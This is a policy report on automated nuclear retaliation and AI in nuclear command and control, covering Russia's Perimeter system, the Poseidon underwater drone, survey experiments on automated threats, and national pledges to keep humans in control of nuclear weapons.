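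Perimeter should also make the defending leader more patient. A leader who might otherwise launch on warning can switch it on and wait to find out whether the warning is real, because retaliation will follow even if the leader dies. Yarynich said this was the system's purpose. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Wired's Russian sources, who said Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". On this view, if the September 1983 alarm had reached the Soviet leader after Perimeter was in service, he could have switched it on and waited.

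This reasoning assumes that both the missiles and the launch order survive the attack. Perimeter cannot launch a missile after a direct hit on its silo, so a leader who expected to lose many silo missiles would still have a reason to fire on warning. Missiles on submarines and trucks weaken that reason.

Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the system, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American bomber sets off a Soviet doomsday machine before the Soviet leaders have announced it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Perimeter has safeguards and is less automatic than the film's machine. But its secrecy posed the same problem. Perimeter had been in service for eight years when the public learned of it from Blair's article.

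Secrecy weakens Yarynich's argument less, because only the Soviet leaders had to know that they could safely wait. Announcing the system would not fully solve the problem of deterrence, because a rival cannot easily check whether the system is on, and if it learns where the bunkers and antennas are, it can target them.

Perimeter also carries a risk of accidental launch. Its sensors detect explosions on the ground, so a nuclear weapon that went off by accident or was fired by a third country might trigger them, though sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip in a warning computer would not. The explosion would produce real tremors and radiation and could cut the link to Moscow, so one event could meet both conditions. Officials would already be expecting an attack, which is why they would have switched the system on. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly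 higher in a crisis.

The system Blair described could respond disastrously even if it detected an attack correctly. If an enemy fired a single warhead at Moscow, the officers in the bunker might be unable to learn that the attack was limited, and the system would launch a massive salvo.

### Weighing enemy strikes against accidents

The two risks can be compared if an enemy strike and an accidental launch would cause equal losses, for example because either would end in the same all-out war. Let a be the yearly chance of an enemy strike without the system, b the chance with it, and e the chance that the system launches by accident. For small chances, the risk of war is a without the system and about b + e with it. Automation therefore pays only if

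a − b > e

That is, it must lower the chance of an enemy strike by more than it adds in accidental launches.

Suppose that in 10,000 years like the present one, the enemy would strike ten times without an automatic system and six times if it knew a machine would retaliate. Suppose also that the equipment would wrongly register both an attack and a loss of communications ten times. A fully automatic system would then prevent four wars and start ten.

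If the bunker also had officers who would refuse to launch in nine of those ten false cases, the enemy might hope that they would also refuse after a real attack. This example therefore assumes that the enemy strikes seven times instead of six.

| Arrangement | Enemy strikes | Accidental launches | Wars in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fully automatic, enemy knows | 6 | 10 | 16 |
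| Officers decide, enemy knows | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Officers decide, enemy does not know | 10 | 1 | 11 |

With these numbers, the system is worth having only if the officers refuse to launch in more than seven of the ten false cases. The secret version makes war more likely unless it also prevents more than one mistaken launch on warning in 10,000 years by giving the leader a reason to wait.

All of these figures are invented, and other guesses would change the ranking. But the fully automatic version would be worthwhile only if the equipment failed fewer than four times in 10,000 years, and no state could show from experience that failures were that rare. The assumption of equal losses also favours the system, because automatic retaliation to an enemy strike would kill many more people without undoing any deaths from the first attack.

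### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed a counterpart that August in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. Their main concern was that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to reach a considered decision and transmit the order. The American command system, they argued, dated from a period when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which left the United States time to react. They concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", while admitting that the idea might seem unfathomable.

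*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the proposal as giving AI control of the launch button. O'Brien (2019) replied in September, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American Dead Hand should "remain a dead issue".

Lowther and McGiffin describe a different problem from the one Perimeter addresses. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. A machine meant to save American silo missiles from a fast attack would have to launch them before the warheads landed, so it would depend on warning satellites and radars and be vulnerable to their false alarms. If it waited for explosions instead, it could still retaliate after the president had been killed, but the silo missiles might already be destroyed. The submarines would remain, and they can wait much longer for an order.

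The United States has prepared for the death of a president in other ways. During the Cold War it authorised commanders in advance to order a launch, which Blair described as an American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people able to give the order. It also had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Neither arrangement let a computer decide whether to retaliate, but giving more people the authority to launch is also dangerous.

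Other objections apply to any AI that would make the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) review them in *Out of the Loop* and find that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use. A program that learns from data needs examples, and there is almost no data on nuclear war. An enemy might also hack the system to start a war or prevent retaliation.

A Soviet program called VRYAN was meant to estimate the probability of an American first strike, which no sensor can measure. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

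### Experiments on automated threats

A state might also want an automated system to make its threats more convincing. If two nuclear states threaten each other, each may doubt that the other would fire and bring on its own destruction. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must do so to avoid a crash. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to fire would similarly give up the ability to back down.

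Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They first read a warning that does not mention a nuclear response, then one in which he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. In one form of the threat, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically when Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

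In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public took part, and about half read each form of the threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Its version of the threats left out the sentences saying outright that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because this wording might have exaggerated the difference. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both forms in random order.

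The table compares the automated threat with the nuclear threat that Putin controlled.

| Participants | Thought nuclear use more likely if NATO crossed the line | More opposed to crossing the line | Thought an accident more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
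| 117 members of Parliament | No significant difference | Yes, by 0.18 on a 7-point scale | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both versions, but were slightly less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

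Making the threat explicitly nuclear had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of people thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after either nuclear threat. In all three experiments, people found the nuclear threats more credible and were less willing to cross the line.

The evidence that automation adds anything to this is modest. Of the three comparisons made with the politicians, only the one on willingness to act showed a significant effect, and it was small. The scenario also removes the secrecy problem by telling participants for certain that the machine is on, whereas a government in a real crisis would have to judge whether its opponent was bluffing. The experiments concern a threat that protects an invasion, so they do not test whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear first strike.

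Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such systems, but they warn that leaders may be tempted to build them. The public's fear of accidents might discourage some leaders. It could also make the threat more effective, since a target that thinks the system might fire by mistake has another reason to back down.

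## Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater robot

The missiles that Perimeter would launch take about half an hour to reach their targets, but Russia is also developing a nuclear weapon, Poseidon, that could travel on its own for days. Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle shaped like a torpedo, at least 20 metres long and about 2 metres wide. A submarine would release it at sea, a small nuclear reactor would drive it across an ocean, and its warhead would explode near an enemy's coast.

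### From a television slide to sea trials

Soviet planners considered a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s as an alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads. According to an October 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, which the Chinese outlet Phoenix published in translation, engineers began preliminary work on Poseidon around 1990 and were testing prototypes by the mid-2000s.

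The public first saw Poseidon in November 2015, when Russian television showed a slide about a project called Status-6. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Leaks Data About Doomsday Underwater Nuclear Drone*, its stated purpose was to destroy economically important coastal areas and contaminate them for a long time. Many specialists doubted that the leak was an accident. *A Status-6 status update* (2016) called the slide an apparent fake linked to a power struggle in the defence ministry, but said a real project might lie behind it. PISM's *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)* reports that other experts suspected Russia was hiding a different weapon, such as a missile launched from the ocean floor.

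President Putin confirmed the programme in March 2018. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported his claims that the vehicle was quiet, dived to extreme depths and moved much faster than any submarine or modern torpedo. By January 2023 the submarine Belgorod had launched dummy versions, according to The Barents Observer's *Poseidon nuclear torpedo tested in Arctic waters is primarily a psychological weapon* (2023). Mind's *russia failed tests of its nuclear torpedo Poseidon* reports that American intelligence judged that another attempted test during the war in Ukraine had failed.

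On 29 October 2025, Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon the day before and that its reactor had run for the first time, for "a certain period of time". He did not say where this happened or how far the vehicle went. Norwegian intelligence, which had confirmed the test of another nuclear-powered weapon, the Burevestnik cruise missile, a week earlier, declined to comment on this one, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone*. Even if Putin's account is accurate, starting the reactor does not show that Poseidon can cross an ocean and find a target.

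The submarine Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry six Poseidons, left the shipyard for its first sea trials on 17 August 2026. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, took the date from Russian military blogs because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The navy originally expected the submarine in 2020. Work on a second one, the Orenburg, began in 2025.

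In mid-2026, Belgorod was still the only carrier in service, and Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* gave the end of the year as the target for commissioning Khabarovsk. Izvestia's experts thought its delivery might take another year or two. They said tests of the weapon were continuing and expected the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

### Range, depth, speed and yield

No independent observer has published measurements of Poseidon's performance. The available figures come from Russian statements, the 2015 slide and analysts' estimates. News reports often repeat old claims alongside newer ones. The table includes figures from the submarine website Covert Shores (2015), a brief from the Hertie School in Berlin, and articles in the newspapers il Giornale (*Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon*) and El Cronista.

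| Source | Range | Depth | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamestown Foundation, on the 2015 slide | 10,000 km | 1,000 m | 56 knots |
| Covert Shores, on the same project in 2015 | 10,000 km | 1,000 m | 100 knots |
| Hertie School | Practically unlimited | 1,000 m | 70 knots |
| il Giornale, 2026 | Over 8,000 km | 900 m | 70 knots |
| Izvestia, 2026 | Almost unlimited | No figure | 60–70 knots |
| El Cronista, 2026 | 10,000 km | 1,000 m | 100 knots |

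Covert Shores called the 100-knot claim unrealistic and suggested that the project's staff might be exaggerating to Putin as well as to the West. It also listed an endurance of about 100 hours for the 10,000-kilometre range, which implies an average speed of only 54 knots. It later estimated the speed at 70 knots. Even that would be much faster than an American attack submarine or an ordinary torpedo, which the Hertie School puts at about 25 and 50 knots respectively.

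Estimates of the warhead's yield differ even more. Il Giornale reports figures of 2, 10 and 100 megatons. Ina Holst-Pedersen Kvam, a researcher at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy, and Janes, a defence publisher, both give 2 megatons, which is more than 100 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Putin has said only that Poseidon is far more powerful than Russia's new Sarmat ICBM, according to TASS's *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers’ heroism*.

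### What the vehicle does by itself

According to public descriptions, people would choose the target and order the launch, as they would with a missile. The vehicle would then steer itself, hold its depth and explode when it calculated that it had reached the target. Grey Dynamics' *Poseidon* describes navigation without direct control as one of the vehicle's defining features.

Poseidon would have to navigate without satellite signals, which do not reach deep water. Submarines estimate their position from their own measured movements, and the error grows with time. If Poseidon's error grew by one nautical mile a day, it would be about six kilometres off course after a voyage of 77 hours. A warhead of several megatons could still devastate a large city from that distance, but it might miss a naval base or explode off the wrong town. The vehicle could correct its position by comparing the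 seabed with a stored map, but the sonar needed to do this might reveal its presence.

A Poseidon sent to fixed coordinates does not choose its target, so it is closer to a very slow cruise missile than to an autonomous weapon system. But the military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov, quoted in Izvestia, says Poseidon could also strike groups of warships. At 70 knots, it would need about ten hours to cover 1,300 kilometres, and in that time a ship moving at 30 knots could travel more than 500 kilometres from where it started. To hit the ship, Poseidon would need either updates on the way or sensors and software that could find and identify ships. In the second case, a machine would select the target of a nuclear weapon. Covert Shores considers Poseidon's usefulness against moving targets unclear.

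### Why nobody may be able to call it back

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The strength of a signal falls with depth as

S = S₀ · e^(−z/δ)

where S₀ is the strength just below the surface, z is the depth in metres and δ is the "skin depth", the distance over which the signal drops to about 37% of its strength. In seawater, δ is roughly 503/√(4f) metres, where f is the frequency in hertz.

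Navies send most radio messages to submerged submarines at around 20,000 hertz. The skin depth at that frequency is 1.8 metres, so a submarine has to bring an antenna close to the surface. Russia also has a transmitter that works at about 82 hertz, for which the skin depth is 28 metres. About 3% of that signal's strength remains at 100 metres, and less than a thousandth of a trillionth remains at Poseidon's reported depth of 1,000 metres. Such low frequencies also carry very little information. Sending a few letters can take minutes, so the transmitter could send a prearranged "stop" but not a new set of orders.

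Poseidon could rise at set times to listen for radio messages, or tow an antenna nearer the surface, but either would make it slower or easier to find. Sound travels much farther than radio in water, and a loud enough signal might cross 10,000 kilometres in a little under two hours. An enemy could hear it too, and might jam it or try to imitate it. Russia has not said publicly whether Poseidon can receive any message after launch.

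Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but little can change during its half-hour flight. At 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 77 hours to cover 10,000 kilometres, or nearly eight hours if a submarine released it 1,000 kilometres from the target. In three days, governments could agree on a ceasefire or discover that they had launched in response to a false alarm. NORAD's officers rejected the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. If a weapon like Poseidon had already been launched in response to one of those warnings, the mistake would have been found long before the weapon arrived, but there might still have been no way to stop it.

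The slow voyage does have some safety advantages. Launching Poseidon quickly brings no benefit, so a leader has no need to fire it on warning of an attack. If a launch turned out to be a mistake, Russia could also tell the other side where the vehicle was going, which might leave time to evacuate a city or attempt an interception. This would require Russia to reveal a secret weapon's route to an enemy, and the enemy to believe the message.

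Designers may have a reason to leave out a recall signal. Anyone who learned to imitate it could stop the weapon, and after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to send it. The conflict between "always" and "never" thus arises again with a weapon that spends days out of reach.

### Waiting on the seabed

Boltenkov also told Izvestia that Poseidon could stay in one place in the ocean until it received a signal to start its mission. 19FortyFive's *Russia’s Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo* describes a similar option, in which the vehicle lies on the seabed until Russia needs it for retaliation. A stationary vehicle would make little noise and survive an attack on the submarines' home ports.

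A Poseidon left waiting on the seabed would need a communication link, which a deep vehicle lacks. Russia would have to leave it in shallower water, give it an antenna on a buoy or cable, or use sound. A Poseidon that waited for a start signal would at least be fail-safe, but one that started when signals stopped would be a dead hand, with no officers to check whether the cause was war or a broken cable. None of the published accounts describes a mode in which a loss of signals starts the vehicle.

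If Poseidon waited alone at sea, Russia would also be leaving a reactor and a nuclear warhead unguarded, possibly for months, where another navy might find them. The planned fleet suggests that Russia intends to keep the weapons aboard submarines. Izvestia's experts expect more carriers because at least one must always be on patrol, a requirement that would matter less if the vehicles could wait alone. Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified* argues that a true roaming drone with unlimited range could leave from a pier and would need neither a launch tube on a huge submarine nor such high speed.

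### Missile defence and the doubts about military value

Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defence, whose interceptors are built to hit warheads in space and cannot stop a weapon a kilometre under water. Liang and Karamitsu (2025) note in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* that he cited the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. Kristensen and colleagues (2026) write that Russian leaders have long been convinced that these defences could one day threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

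Russia doesn't need Poseidon to get past American missile defences today. It has well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles, and the United States has only a few dozen interceptors designed to stop ICBMs. Poseidon would be more useful against a much larger defence in the future, but even then Russia could probably add warheads and decoys to its missiles for less money. The Carnegie Endowment reported in February 2026 that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces had fallen from 95% to 92%, while Putin seemed far more interested in projects such as Poseidon.

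Poseidon also might not reach its target, though Boltenkov thinks that only some torpedoes could catch it, and then only with great luck. A vehicle moving at 70 knots would probably be loud, which would give defenders hours to prepare. They could also try to sink the few vessels that carry it before launch.

Kvam calls Poseidon "primarily a psychological weapon". She thinks its wartime role would be a "third strike" on coastal cities after the main war had been decided, and that Russia hopes the threat will push a stronger opponent into negotiating earlier. The threat would work best before launch, since an opponent has little reason to make concessions once nobody can stop the weapon. Scott Savitz, quoted in Starr's *Here's why you shouldn't fear Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo*, compares governments that boast of such "supposed superweapons" to James Bond villains.

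### The radioactive tsunami

Russian state media have said that Poseidon would cause a tsunami, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) describes tabloid stories of a radioactive wave 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) high hitting Britain. An earthquake can cause a tsunami that crosses an ocean because it moves a huge area of seabed at once, but an explosion pushes water outwards from a single point, and the waves shrink quickly as they spread.

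In 1946 the United States exploded a bomb of about 23 kilotons under water at Bikini Atoll. The waves were about 29 metres high 300 metres from the explosion, but less than 3 metres high at 3.7 kilometres. In deep water, wave height grows roughly with the square root of the yield. By that rule, a 2-megaton warhead would raise waves about nine times as high, or 25 metres at 3.7 kilometres and 2 metres at 50 kilometres. For 100 megatons, the rule gives a little under 200 metres at 3.7 kilometres, but the sea near most harbours is too shallow for such a wave to form. These rough extrapolations from one test in a lagoon are consistent with terrible local flooding, but they do not support the idea that a wave could flood a whole country.

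The radioactivity is a more realistic danger. The Bikini explosion drenched the target ships in contaminated water, and the US Navy could not clean most of them. Kvam says Poseidon's warhead contains cobalt to increase the contamination, though Russia has not confirmed this. Neutrons from the explosion would turn ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity about every five years, so a contaminated port could remain dangerous for decades.

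### Arms control and North Korea's drone

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) records. It covered ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon is none of these, so the treaty never limited it. The treaty did let either side raise questions about new kinds of strategic weapons in a joint commission, but that option ended when the treaty expired.

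Two older treaties still apply to Russia. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions under water, so Russia cannot lawfully test the complete weapon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve nautical miles from the coast. It may not rule out a Poseidon waiting on the seabed, because the United States took the view that a submarine resting on the bottom would not violate the treaty, and Russia could argue the same for a vehicle that can move away.

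North Korea says it also has a nuclear underwater drone, called Haeil, the Korean word for tsunami. In 2023 its state media reported one test of more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres, and another in which a version called Haeil-2 covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours. With that range and a speed of about 8 knots, the drone could threaten ports in South Korea or Japan but not cross the Pacific. South Korea's military said North Korea had probably exaggerated or invented its claims. If they are true, Haeil could also spend days too deep for ordinary submarine radio to reach it.

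## AI in nuclear command, and the pledges to keep humans in control

Poseidon would steer itself after people had ordered its launch. In nuclear command, AI would mostly be used earlier, to help prepare the warnings and advice a leader uses to decide whether to order a launch. Seven nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in how much of this earlier use they cover.

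It is hard to tell how much AI these systems already contain. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence networks and conventional weapons, and would probably reach NC3 itself within ten years.

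Six months earlier, in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton had told a Senate subcommittee that Strategic Command, which he then led, would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". The two statements are compatible if Cotton meant tools that help his staff prepare information. The warning software already in service follows fixed rules, so most of the AI uses described here are plans or possibilities.

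### How an error could reach the president

Sensor fusion combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture. A program that did this well could recognise an attack sooner than officers comparing several screens, and it might learn to ignore sunlight on clouds. But in 1979 and 1980, American officers rejected false warnings by comparing NORAD's processed data with separate readings from the satellites and radars. If one program merged those readings before anyone saw them, a mistake in the program would look like agreement between the sensors. The warning teams would report high confidence, and the president would hear that two kinds of sensor had apparently confirmed an attack.

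Some invented numbers show how much protection this would remove. Suppose the satellites and the radars each have a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false attack in any month. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in about 1 month in 10,000. If the fusion program also wrongly reports that both sensors show an attack in 1 month in 1,000, false alarms will pass the two-sensor test in about 11 months in 10,000. That is eleven times as often, even though the program is ten times as reliable as either sensor.

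Intelligence analysis affects the decision less visibly. Analysts use software to search satellite images and intercepted messages for signs that another country is preparing for war. Their conclusions influence how likely officials think an attack is. Using the earlier false-alarm figures, an alarm has about a 13% chance of being real in a week when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000. If a program wrongly reported that Russian leaders were moving into bunkers, officials might raise their estimate to 1 in 10, and the same alarm would then seem 94% likely to be real, even though the warning system had not changed.

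Shanahan worries about this indirect route because the people making the decision may not know that AI has shaped their view of the crisis. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and a colleague might copy the summary into a briefing without mentioning where it came from. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

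AI could also help to draft the options that a president chooses from. Planners prepare these in peacetime, working out which weapons to aim at which targets and how many people would die. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists operational planning among the tasks that AI could make more efficient, and software might quickly revise a plan after an attack had destroyed some of the forces in it. Because the whole briefing may last only a minute, the president would probably hear only the total number of deaths, which the program might have underestimated. An officer who knew the plans might notice a wrong number, but it would be harder to notice that the program had left out an option.

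A communications program could reroute messages through a damaged network faster than operators could, switching between cables, satellites and aircraft. If it chose a bad route, a correction to a false warning might reach the president too late, or the president's order might not reach the forces. The program should not be able to create a launch order by mistake, because crews check each message against codes in their own safes. Crews would lose that protection if software checked the codes instead.

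Maintenance is the safest of these uses. If a program wrongly predicts which parts will fail, a radar could be out of service when it is needed, or the president could get an inaccurate count of working missiles. But people usually have weeks to find such errors, and a technician can inspect the equipment. Shanahan also sees clear value and little risk in using AI for work such as warhead design and weapon safety.

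### The case for speed

The military argument for AI starts from the shortage of time. Satellites, radars and intelligence agencies produce far more data than officers can read during a missile's flight. If software sorted the data sooner, the president would have longer to think. The lowest estimate of the president's decision time is two minutes, so one extra minute would increase it by half.

Software might also improve the warnings, because it is not subject to fatigue and can compare a new signal with every earlier one on record. Shanahan accepts that AI could make early warning more accurate and help states monitor arms control agreements, both of which could make nuclear war less likely. Cotton assured the senators that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

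Faster data processing could save a little time, but whether leaders would gain that time depends on what "accelerate decision-making" means. The president can deliberate for longer if the staff finish their work sooner. But if the whole process speeds up, including the president's part, an opponent may feel it has to hurry too. Shanahan thinks the dangers of greatly shortening nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

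### Scarce data, opaque outputs and false inputs

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no recordings of one to train a program on. They have data from test launches of one or two missiles, and they can simulate larger attacks. But a simulation includes only what its designers expect an attack to look like. In November 1979, test data simulating an attack appeared on NORAD's screens, and it would have closely matched the training data of a program trained on such simulations.

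The shortage of data also makes it hard to show that a program is reliable. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

P(no false alarms) = e^(−rn)

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. At the usual 95% confidence level, n years without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 3/n a year. Ten years without one would be compatible with a true rate of almost one every three years. To show that the rate was below one a century, the program would have to run for 300 years without one. Engineers can replay years of stored sensor data in a few days, but the recordings contain only the kinds of false signal that have already occurred, and the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 each had a new cause.

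Officers usually cannot check how a program that has learned from data reached its estimate. In June 1980, officers grew suspicious partly because the numbers of missiles on their screens kept changing in ways that made no sense. They would not have had that clue if the screens had shown nothing but a 97% probability of attack. A good program could display the evidence behind its estimate, but somebody would still need time to read it. Automation bias adds to the problem, because people are more likely to trust the machine when they are under stress and short of time.

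An enemy could feed the program false information. Shanahan's example is faked audio or video of a political or military leader making a statement during a crisis. Someone could also corrupt the data a program learns from, so that it later misreads a particular signal. The purpose might be to hide an attack or to make a rival appear to be preparing one. A third party might also do this to make two nuclear states fight each other.

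Someone who broke into the computers could do similar damage from inside. Both this danger and ordinary malfunctions are older than AI. Switzerland made this point at the United Nations in 2025, when it complained that a draft resolution confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. In 1980, NORAD's engineers could look for a faulty part, but if an intruder slightly altered a learned program, there might be no broken part or wrong line of code to find.

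Errors can also grow as they pass from one program to another. If a report goes through five programs that each handle it correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, it has about a 95% chance of arriving intact. People between the programs can catch some errors, but they may also mistake repetition for confirmation, for example when two agencies report the same troop movement because both used the same faulty image analysis. Shanahan calls for studies that trace such connections through conventional forces and intelligence systems as well as NC3, but admits that no current simulation can capture the whole network in a real crisis.

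He considered language models an underestimated risk. In September 2025, he judged even the most advanced ones too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but they still have no real nuclear crises to learn from, and tests in simulated crises are only a partial substitute.

### The wording of the pledges

In 2021, a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain published its own promise in June 2022, and that August it issued a paper with the United States and France for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The three countries promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. As Shanahan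 points out, the paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies to any kind of machine.

The most important word in the pledge is "informing", because it requires people to take part in producing the warning and the advice as well as in making the decision. When President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement by the United States and China together, but it covers only the decision, not the warning and advice that lead up to it.

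A month later, Congress adopted another wording in the defence act for 2025. The House of Representatives had approved a ban on spending federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that supported the ban. The compromise, section 1638, states a policy but leaves out the spending ban. Its text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws, makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A positive action is something a person deliberately does, such as turning a key, so merely failing to stop a machine does not count. The section also protects the checking of messages from commanders, but it does not require a person to take part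 in the warning or the advice.

The three texts differ in how much automation they would allow. Suppose that a program merges the sensor data, declares an attack certain and recommends a response. The president approves it, and software then sends the order and fires the missiles without any crew. The Biden–Xi statement would arguably permit all of this, because a person made the decision. Section 1638 would rule out the launch without a crew but not the automated warning and advice. The 2022 paper would require people at every stage that counted as "critical", a word that the three governments did not define.

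The United States changed the wording of its pledge slightly between administrations. The Biden administration's nuclear policy review of October 2022 called for a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing them. The newer wording sounds firmer and drops the undefined word "critical", but it might allow a single person somewhere in the process to satisfy the requirement, whereas the older text required a human for each critical action. Both versions apply to ending nuclear use as well as starting it, so a machine could not call off an attack on its own either.

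The table compares the main pledges, using texts the Arms Control Association had collected by July 2026. The Russian wording is an unofficial machine translation.

| Who made the pledge | Date | Central wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" | How far AI may shape the advice to politicians |
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | Human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Which actions are critical, and how much involvement is enough |
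| United States and China | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything before and after the decision |
| US Congress | December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Warning, intelligence and advice |
| China | November 2025 | People take "the ultimate responsibility" and weapons are "under human control" | Whether a person must approve each use |
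| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | What counts as control |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing decisions | Whether every step needs a person |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Who must decide if the leaders are dead |

Britain says explicitly that its pledge holds however it uses AI in its strategic systems, so it clearly expects to use some. France has not issued its own version of the joint pledge, but it referred to that pledge again in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference. China's word "responsibility" is weaker than "decision", because a commander can be responsible for what a machine did without having chosen it. India's phrase covers all decisions about nuclear weapons, which could include moving them or raising their readiness.

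Russia's report adds that the country's highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. This describes an ordinary launch order better than Perimeter, where officers in a bunker might have to make the decision after those leaders had died. Russia has also opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

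Pakistan, by contrast, supported meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons in a submission to the United Nations and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. It also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a 2024 document from a military AI summit in South Korea, which repeats the "informing and executing" formula. The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

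The US State Department's first draft of an international declaration on military AI listed keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons as a good practice for all states, but according to Shanahan, the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### The votes at the United Nations

To try to turn these separate promises into a common demand, Mexico drafted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in NC3 that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry them out. A General Assembly resolution of this kind is not binding.

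The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

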